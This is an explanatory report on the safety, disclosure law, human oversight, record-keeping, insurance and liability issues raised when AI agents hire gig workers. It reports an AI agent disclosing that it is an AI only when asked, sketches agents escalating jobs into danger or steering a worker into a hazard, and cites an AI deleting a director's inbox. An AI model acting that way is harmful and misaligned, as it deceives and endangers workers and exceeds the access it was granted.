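| The known hazards | "The road is busy, so stay on the pavement. We have not seen the site" |
| The pay if they stop | The full fee if anything looks unsafe |
| A human contact | The name and number of someone who will answer until the job is over |

The notice should come from the hirer and appear in the listing, so that workers see it before they spend time on the job or travel to it. The platform's labels are not enough, since RentAHuman described posters as human even when software had posted the job.

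A worker can tap "I agree" without understanding the hazards, so the AI agent can ask one question whose answer would reveal a misunderstanding, such as "Where will you stand?" If a photographer replies "on the traffic island", the agent has a chance to prevent an accident.

Some workers may invent a hazard and collect the money. If the fee is $10 and one worker in 20 does this, the promise costs the company an average of 50 cents a job. For a $500 job, the company could instead promise to pay for travel and the time already spent.

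### Disclosure laws in December 2026

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Article 50 also requires the information to be clear and given no later than the first interaction. Telling applicants only when they ask, as Luna sometimes did, would therefore not comply. The rule protects contractors as well as employees, and the Act's exemption for open-source software does not cover it.

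Amendments agreed in May 2026 gave providers of existing systems until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content, but did not change the date Article 50(1) starts to apply. They also postponed the rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Those rules will cover many systems that choose, manage or dismiss workers, and will require companies that use these systems to inform the people affected and assign competent people to oversee the systems.

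Article 50 of the EU AI Act makes the provider, usually the agent builder, responsible for ensuring that people are told they are dealing with an AI, but it does not require anyone to name the principal. Under EU data protection law, a company that collects an applicant's personal data must normally identify itself and give contact details. British data protection law has a similar requirement, but Britain has no general rule that an AI must disclose that it is an AI. Neither data protection requirement applies to someone handling data for purely personal or household purposes, so a householder's AI agent could hire a courier without naming the householder.

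American rules are narrower. California's 2018 bot law forbids using a bot online to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a commercial transaction. A job offer might count as an attempt to buy services, but the law requires intent to deceive and would not cover Luna's telephone interviews, because it applies only online. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to notify employees when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, discipline and dismissal. From 1 January 2027, California privacy regulations will require larger businesses to give notice before letting software make certain decisions about employees and contractors with little or no human involvement.

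For a hirer who works in several countries, giving all six points to every worker is simpler than deciding which notice each one is entitled to.

### When the instructions change

The check before posting covers only the original job. Suppose the insurance company in Ohio has hired someone to photograph a roof with a pole camera. The pictures are blurred, and the AI agent writes, "Could you get a bit higher?" The worker fetches a ladder. The agent has turned a job on the ground into work at height without mentioning a roof or a ladder.

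The separate software that checked the original listing should therefore also check every new instruction about place, method, equipment or timing. The worker's reports should trigger a new check too. If the worker reports that it has started to rain, the old assessment is out of date even though the instructions haven't changed. A mid-job instruction about how to do the job can also count as retained control.

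Improvised solutions deserve particular suspicion. Mona ordered 120 eggs for the Stockholm café, which has no stove. When the staff explained that they could not cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and the staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode (Willison, 2026). The staff knew the equipment and felt able to object, but a gig worker paid only on completion might have tried the oven.

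### Refusing and stopping

Australia's model safety law gives workers, including contractors, a right to stop work if they reasonably fear a serious risk to their health or safety from an immediate hazard. They must tell the business that they have stopped as soon as they can. The law also prohibits a business from ending someone's contract, or refusing to engage them, because they raised a safety concern. An AI agent that stops offering jobs to couriers who complain about safety could put its principal in breach.

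Britain protects employees and people in the intermediate "worker" category from punishment for leaving a place where they reasonably believe there is serious and imminent danger. People genuinely in business on their own account have no such protection. American federal protection covers only employees. In *Whirlpool v. Marshall* (1980), two factory employees refused to walk on a wire screen from which a colleague had recently fallen to his death. The Supreme Court upheld a regulation protecting such refusals, but noted that it did not require the employer to pay for the work they refused to do.

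A hirer should go further than these laws. Workers who refuse any part of a job for safety reasons should keep their pay, their rating and their chance of future work, even if they turn out to be wrong about the danger. Otherwise, they will hesitate to refuse when the danger is real. The principal should also check what its AI agent stores about these workers, because a note such as "unreliable, abandoned job" would count against the worker the next time the agent hires.

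The AI agent may ask the worker for facts that help someone decide what to do next, such as "Is the whole step icy?" It should not try to change the worker's mind by asking "Are you sure you can't manage it?", because that puts pressure on a person who has already answered.

### When contact is lost

In June, the psychiatry researchers John Torous and Jill Noorily tried to buy two mugs at Andon Market, The Next Web reports. Luna was offline and nobody had authorised the employee in the shop to accept cash or a card, so the purchase took about two weeks of emails. The delay did no harm, but a worker halfway through a dangerous job would have been stuck in the same way.

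Before the job starts, the worker needs a rule they can follow without the AI agent, such as "If nobody answers for ten minutes, stop, go somewhere safe and call this number. You will still be paid." Ten minutes suits a delivery but is too long for someone working near machinery.

If a worker misses an agreed check-in, a timer should alert a person, who telephones the worker and then, if necessary, the site or the emergency services. The AI agent should not treat the silence as abandonment and send a replacement. If fumes in a basement have overcome the first worker, they may overcome the replacement too.

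### Decisions that a human should take

The AI agent can act alone when it makes a job safer or stops it. It should need a human's approval to restart a job, make it more dangerous, or make any decision that could cost a worker their income.

| The AI agent can do this alone | A human should decide this |
|---|---|
| Pause or cancel a job | Whether to resume after a safety report |
| Extend or remove a deadline | Whether to add work at height, on a live road, near electricity or inside an occupied home |
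| Pay a worker who has stopped | Whether to withhold pay |
| Report that a worker has missed a check-in | Whether to send anyone else to the site |
| Collect the record of someone's work | Whether to dismiss or exclude them |

Jobs should run only while the human contact is on duty. This limits what an AI agent can do at night, but a company that cannot afford to have someone answer the phone is also unable to supervise the work properly.

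The law requires only some of this. A California bill, the "No Robo Bosses" Act, would have required human oversight of promotion, discipline and dismissal (Fortune, 2025), but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. *From Hire to Fire*, a paper in a University of Miami law journal, argues that the law on dismissals by machines must focus on human involvement.

### Whether human review becomes a formality

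Critics object that people who review software's decisions soon approve whatever it recommends, and there is good evidence that this happens. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had used software to reject more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. In the same year, an Amsterdam appeals court found that Uber had not shown that its staff played much more than a symbolic role in its decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts.

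At Andon Market, people seem to have influenced the AI agent, Luna, rather than the other way round. According to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*, Luna first recommended a formal warning and agreed to dismissal after people prompted it further. If the people who review a decision have also steered the AI agent towards it, the agent's recommendation adds little independent judgement, though it may make the decision look more objective.

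The objection is a good reason to review fewer decisions, but not to stop reviewing them. Suppose an AI agent runs 500 jobs a day and 2 per cent produce a safety report. At ten minutes each, one person could review the ten reports in less than two hours. Unlike someone working through a queue of insurance claims, the reviewer can also telephone the worker for information the software lacks.

California's new privacy regulations contain a useful test of whether a reviewer is really involved in a decision: the reviewer must understand the software's output, examine it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. For a safety report, this means reading the worker's own messages instead of the AI agent's summary, and having the power to spend money on a safer method. It also helps if the reviewer forms a view before seeing what the agent recommends. If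 the reviewer doesn't reply, the job should stay stopped.

The company can test whether review works by adding invented jobs to the queue. If 20 of these are plainly dangerous and a reviewer approves five, the company knows before anyone gets hurt that review is failing.

Workers should also be able to challenge a decision, because they have more reason than a tired reviewer to find the mistake. Wikipedia's volunteers objected to ClueBot, a program that evaluated their edits and sometimes overruled them. In response, its developers refined its rules, limited its authority and created formal ways to contest its decisions (University of Colorado Boulder, 2026). Wikipedia's editors could argue together in public for weeks, but a courier usually has only a telephone and a few minutes, so the human contact must be able to change the decision during the call.

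### A dog at the gate

The United States Postal Service counted more than 6,000 dog attacks on its employees in 2024, so any company that sends people to homes should expect this problem. Suppose the printing company in Sydney has sent its courier to a customer's house, where a large dog is loose in the front yard. The courier writes, "Aggressive dog at the gate."

The separate software should pause the job as soon as it detects a safety report, without waiting for the model to judge how dangerous the dog is. It sends a prepared reply that tells the courier to stay outside and explains that the deadline no longer applies and the company will pay the full 30 dollars whatever happens. The AI agent then asks whether the dog can get out. If it can, or if the courier isn't sure, the courier should leave at once.

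Meanwhile, the agent asks the customer to shut the dog indoors and alerts the company's dispatcher. The customer may reply that the dog has never bitten anyone, but even if true, that does not show how it will react to a stranger in a helmet carrying a large box. The dispatcher should let the delivery resume only if the customer has shut the dog away and the courier agrees that it is safe, or if the customer can collect the box without letting the dog out.

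The AI agent should not suggest the side gate, because it doesn't know whether the dog can reach that too. It also should not offer the courier another 20 dollars to go in. By sending the message, the courier has told the company about the danger, and an instruction to continue would be strong evidence against the company if the dog bit.

If nobody has resolved the problem after ten minutes, the courier takes the box back and the company pays another 30 dollars for the return trip, bringing the cost of the failed delivery to 60 dollars. If a serious bite would cause a loss of 20,000 dollars, stopping is worthwhile when the risk of such a bite is greater than about 1 in 333. Australia's "grossly disproportionate" test would probably require the company to stop at an even lower risk.

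The dispatcher then adds the dog to the company's record for that address and reports it to the platform. The next time the customer orders catalogues, the AI agent should ask where the dog will be before it offers anyone the job.

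## Records, compensation and shared liability after an injury

Some workers will get hurt even when the hirer is careful. Mixon's gig worker broke an ankle in a California warehouse after an AI agent sent them along an open drainage channel. Suppose this time that the agent works for a prospective buyer of the packing machine, who uses an anonymous account on a gig platform. Assume also that the company running the warehouse was not at fault, since the channel was in plain view.

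### What the worker should do first

The worker should get medical help and tell the doctor how the accident happened, because notes made that day connect the injury to the job. If possible, they or someone with them should photograph the channel before anybody covers it.

Next, they should save the listing and every message, with the times. A listing can disappear from public view. When Mehta and Deshkumar collected RentAHuman's tasks in February, the site's public data left out hidden or deleted tasks. It did include the platform's identifier for each account, which is much more useful to a lawyer than a display name.

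A card payment or bank transfer may also help identify the hirer. But Becher lists cryptocurrency among RentAHuman's payment methods, and a cryptocurrency payment may reveal only the address of a digital wallet.

A worker should read the conditions before accepting a quick payment. Under its Taskprotect terms, Taskrabbit may offer up to £1,000 for an injury caused by another user's negligence, if the claim arrives within 30 days. Anyone who takes the money must release Taskrabbit from further liability for the incident. The terms also exclude losses that result from a client's instructions, so a worker injured by following an AI agent's faulty instructions might get nothing.

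California generally allows two years to sue over a personal injury, and England allows three. A Californian who may be an employee should also notify the employer in writing within 30 days to protect a claim for workers' compensation.

### What the companies should have kept

| Record | Who should keep it | What it could establish about the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| The original instruction | Principal and agent builder | Whether the buyer asked for this route or only for photographs |
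| The files and messages that reached the model | Agent builder | Whether the AI agent had a floor plan or a warning about the channel |
| The risk check and its result | Agent builder | Whether any software checked the route |
| All messages to and from the worker | Platform and agent builder | The exact instruction, and when the worker received it |
| Human approvals | Principal | Who saw the route and could have changed it |
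| Identity, connection and payment details | Platform | Who the buyer is |

The AI agent's own explanation is a poor substitute for these records. IMDA warns that a model's explanation of its reasoning is just more generated text, and may leave out steps that led to the decision. Li, an actuary, describes two incidents in which it was hard to reconstruct what the OpenClaw software had done and why. In one of them, it deleted a Meta director's inbox.

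If the agent builder has kept the inputs and can still run the same version of the model, an expert can repeat the decision many times. If the AI agent chooses the route beside the channel in 90 of 100 attempts, the builder could hardly call the instruction a rare error. If the agent chooses it only once, the worker would need other evidence that the builder should have caught the problem.

From December 2027, the EU AI Act will require companies that use high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Six months is too short for injury claims, so a careful company would keep the record of each job until the time limit for suing has passed. It could delete location data much sooner if nobody has reported an injury.

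American courts let a claimant demand relevant records from an opponent and subpoena them from people and companies outside the lawsuit. A company must preserve records once it should expect a lawsuit. But in federal court, a judge can tell the jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the company only if it meant to deprive the other side of them. A company that routinely deletes records after 30 days might therefore go largely unpunished. The worker should write to the platform and the agent builder at once, name the records listed in the table, and ask both to suspend automatic deletion.

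In Britain and the EU, the worker can also request a copy of their personal data, which normally costs nothing and takes up to a month. This should produce their messages and ratings, though not the AI agent's full log. British and Australian safety inspectors can demand documents whether or not anyone sues. Under the EU's new product liability rules, a court can also demand them once the claim is plausible.

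### Reporting the injury to a regulator

The eCFR's *Reporting fatalities, hospitalizations, amputations, and losses of an eye* requires American employers to tell OSHA about an employee's work-related death within eight hours, and about an in-patient hospitalisation, an amputation or the loss of an eye within 24 hours. California's eight-hour deadline covers serious injuries as well as deaths. An employer need not make such a report if the hospital puts a worker's injured ankle in a cast and sends the worker home, but must do so if the worker has an operation and is then kept in hospital.

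If the worker is self-employed, nobody has to report the broken ankle to OSHA. Fisher Phillips' *Who Should Notify OSHA of a Workplace Injury* (2020) explains that a business may have to report an injury suffered by a worker it does not employ. This depends mainly on who supervises the worker from day to day. A company whose AI agent directs an agency worker's every step could be that supervisor.

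If an employer doesn't learn of an event immediately, the federal reporting deadline runs from when someone reports it to the employer or any of its agents. An employer should assume that "agents" includes AI agents and have its software alert a human to any mention of an injury. Reporting an injury does not mean the employer was at fault, according to a note in the Code of Federal Regulations (2016).

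In Great Britain, a broken ankle must be reported even if the worker is self-employed. If it happens on someone else's business premises, the company that controls the premises must report it, so the duty would fall on the warehouse company, not the buyer. In Australia, a business must notify the regulator as soon as it learns that its work has killed or seriously injured someone, including a contractor. Serious injuries include those that need immediate in-patient treatment. Whoever controls the site must normally leave the scene undisturbed until an inspector arrives.

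### Workers' compensation and accident cover

A self-employed worker usually has no workers' compensation insurance unless they bought it. Platforms make this explicit. Instawork's *Contractor Services Agreement*, for example, states that the company will not obtain it for contractors, and Taskrabbit denies any responsibility for it.

A worker without workers' compensation may still be an employee for other purposes. In *Rawlins v. Myint* (July 2026), a New York court left a jury to decide whether an Uber driver was an employee under the state's tort law, according to WorkersCompensation.com's *Despite Lack of Workers’ Comp, N.Y. Court Finds Triable Issues* (2026).

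Some governments require platforms to buy accident insurance for their workers. California's Proposition 22 requires ride-hailing and delivery companies to provide their drivers with at least $1 million in cover for medical costs and lost income. Since January 2025, Singapore has required similar platforms to give their workers the same level of injury insurance as employees. Both laws are limited to these kinds of platforms, so they would not help someone hired to photograph a packing machine.

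Insurance that platforms provide voluntarily often protects the customer rather than the worker. Airbnb's *Experiences & Services Liability Insurance Program Summary* (2026) describes cover for hosts whose guests get hurt. It would not pay for a host's own broken ankle. RentAHuman's home page explains escrow and payment but does not mention injuries or insurance.

### Insurance that excludes AI

The best remaining source of money is probably the buyer's general liability insurance, which covers a business when someone other than an employee gets hurt. Standard American policies exclude employees' injuries because workers' compensation is meant to cover them. A hirer who wrongly treats an employee as a contractor may therefore be covered by neither kind of insurance.

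Hirers who use AI agents now face another gap, in their liability insurance. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. CG 40 47 matters most to hirers because it removes general liability cover for bodily injury. CG 35 08 does the same for insurance on products and completed work, so it matters more to agent builders. CG 40 48 excludes only harms such as defamation, so it would not affect a claim for a broken ankle.

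The insurance exclusion CG 35 08 (Insurance Services Office, *Exclusion*, 2025) removes cover for bodily injury "arising out of" generative AI. It defines generative AI as a machine-based learning system or model, trained on data, that can create content or responses. An AI agent that writes job descriptions fits this definition. Another exclusion, CG 40 47, uses the same phrase, as quoted in *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026).

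CG 35 08 also does not require the policyholder to have used the AI. If CG 40 47 works the same way, the warehouse company could lose cover for a visitor's fall merely because somebody else's AI agent chose the route. Other exclusions apply only to the policyholder's own use of AI but exclude a broader range of claims related to that use. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) quotes one that bars claims "in any way involving" the insured's actual or alleged use of generative AI.

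The buyer's insurer would argue that the fall arose out of generative AI because an AI agent wrote the instruction. The buyer would reply that the worker fell into a channel, as people did long before AI, and that a clerk could have suggested the same route. *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies* (Crawford, 2026) says that courts tend to interpret exclusions narrowly and against the insurer. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that an executive at the insurance broker Marsh thinks it will be "impossible to unbundle" AI from the other causes of many losses.

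Crawford represents policyholders and Marsh sells insurance to businesses, so both have an interest in broad cover. The insurer still has the better argument in this case, because the worker's complaint is about the AI agent's instruction. If the agent had only asked for photographs and the worker had picked the route, the exclusion would be much harder to apply.

It is unclear how many policies contain these exclusions. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, citing The Information, reports that Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked state regulators to let them exclude AI from general liability policies, and that regulators approved more than 80 per cent of the requests. Approval allows an insurer to use an exclusion but does not require it to. In Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), an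 executive who helped write the ISO forms did not know how many insurers were adopting them, and a lawyer said there was no leading court case yet.

A hirer should therefore search its policy for "CG 40 47" and similar wording before letting an AI agent post jobs. It may be able to buy separate AI cover, with limits of $2 million to $50 million, according to PYMNTS. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes a policy designed by the insurance start-up Testudo that includes bodily injury from reliance on AI outputs. The policy is claims-made, so it generally pays only if the claim arrives while the policy is in force. A hirer that cancels it after a year may have no cover if an injured worker sues in the second year.

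### Dividing an $80,000 loss

The figures in this example are invented. The broken ankle costs the worker $80,000, and a court assigns 50 per cent of the fault to the buyer, 15 per cent to the platform, 5 per cent to the developer and 30 per cent to the worker for not looking down. Most courts reduce compensation by the worker's share of the fault, so the worker can recover $56,000 if all three pay: $40,000 from the buyer, $12,000 from the platform and $4,000 from the developer.

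If nobody can trace the buyer, the worker gets $16,000 under several liability, because each defendant pays only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the worker can claim the full $56,000 from any one defendant. The platform would have to pay it all and then try to recover $4,000 from the developer and $40,000 from the missing buyer.

Many places use neither rule in its pure form. The California row assumes that $50,000 of the loss is economic, such as medical bills and lost earnings, and that the other $30,000 is for pain and similar harm.

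| Rule | Where it applies | What the worker receives |
|---|---|---|
| Any fault by the worker normally defeats the claim | Maryland | $0 |
| Several liability | Arizona, in most cases | $16,000 |
| The remaining parties, including the worker, divide the missing share according to fault | Uniform Comparative Fault Act, a 1977 American model law | $32,000 |
| Joint and several liability for economic loss only | California | $41,000 |
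| Joint and several liability for the whole loss | England | $56,000 |

In California, the worker can claim 70 per cent of the economic loss, or $35,000, from either defendant. The platform and the developer each owe only their own share of the rest, and those shares total $6,000.

The worker can recover any of these amounts only if the platform and the developer owed the worker a duty, which is doubtful in many American cases. Several liability also encourages both to blame the buyer, who is absent and can't dispute it. The platform saves $8,000 for every ten percentage points of fault it shifts to the buyer.

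Joint and several liability has the opposite problem. The platform pays 70 per cent of the loss although it was only half as much at fault as the worker. It is still the better rule when the platform let an anonymous account send someone into a building, because the platform could have found out who the buyer was and the worker could not. The rule is harder to justify for the developer, which could owe $56,000 for 5 per cent of the fault and had no control over who opened an account.

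### Four ways to close the gap

Under several liability, the worker loses $40,000 because the buyer is missing. The cheapest remedy is to verify hirers before they can send anyone to a physical address. Some marketplaces instead have more verification for workers than for hirers. Under KlawWorker's *Terms & Conditions* (2026), an AI agent needs only an access token and enough money to pay for the job, while workers can go through three levels of verification, up to a government identity document. By contrast, on Agentalent, a marketplace where companies hire AI agents instead of people, *Trust & Safety* requires a named, verified human to take legal responsibility for every agent.

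The best objection is that knowing who the buyer is may not get the worker any more money. If the verified buyer is a company with no assets, the worker still gets only $16,000.

Compulsory insurance would solve that problem, but insurers may not sell it at a price that is affordable for small jobs. Lyons points out that insurers have little loss history to work from and that one AI error can produce thousands of identical claims. This is a strong objection to insuring everything an AI agent might do, but a weaker one to accident cover for the worker. Insurers have long experience with injuries such as broken ankles, and an accident policy can pay out no matter who wrote the instruction.

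The price of insurance is uncertain because nobody has published the injury figures needed to estimate it. If one job in 10,000 causes an $80,000 loss, the insurer must charge at least $8 a job, about a third of the $25 median price that Mehta and Deshkumar found on RentAHuman. If the rate is one in 100,000, the insurer needs to charge only 80 cents a job plus its costs.

A legislature could instead make the platform pay the hirer's share whenever nobody can find the hirer. This would give the platform a strong reason to check identities. The law would have to override terms such as KlawWorker's, which limit the platform's liability to the greater of $100 or three months' fees. KlawWorker charges no platform fees, so its limit would be $100.

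But the first claim might bankrupt a small platform. Keeping 15 per cent of each $25 job, it would need about 10,700 jobs to pay $40,000, roughly twice as many as RentAHuman had completed by March. The rule would be fairer if platforms that had properly checked the hirer's identity were exempt. Honest platforms could then avoid most of the cost, and the worker would lose out only when somebody had deceived a careful platform.

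**A no-fault fund**, paid for by a small charge on every job, could cover those remaining cases. Britain's Motor Insurers' Bureau, which motor insurers finance, compensates people injured by untraced drivers. New Zealand covers almost everyone injured in an accident, but in return it largely bars them from suing for compensation.

Fraud is the most serious objection to a fund for gig workers. Someone who broke an ankle playing football could have an AI agent post a job from an anonymous account, then take the job themselves and claim to have fallen on the way. The fund could require prompt medical notes and proof that the worker was at the site, but a determined cheat could arrange both. The fund should pay only when the platform has verified the hirer's identity and the hirer has still disappeared, because a cheat would then need a false identity as well as an injury.
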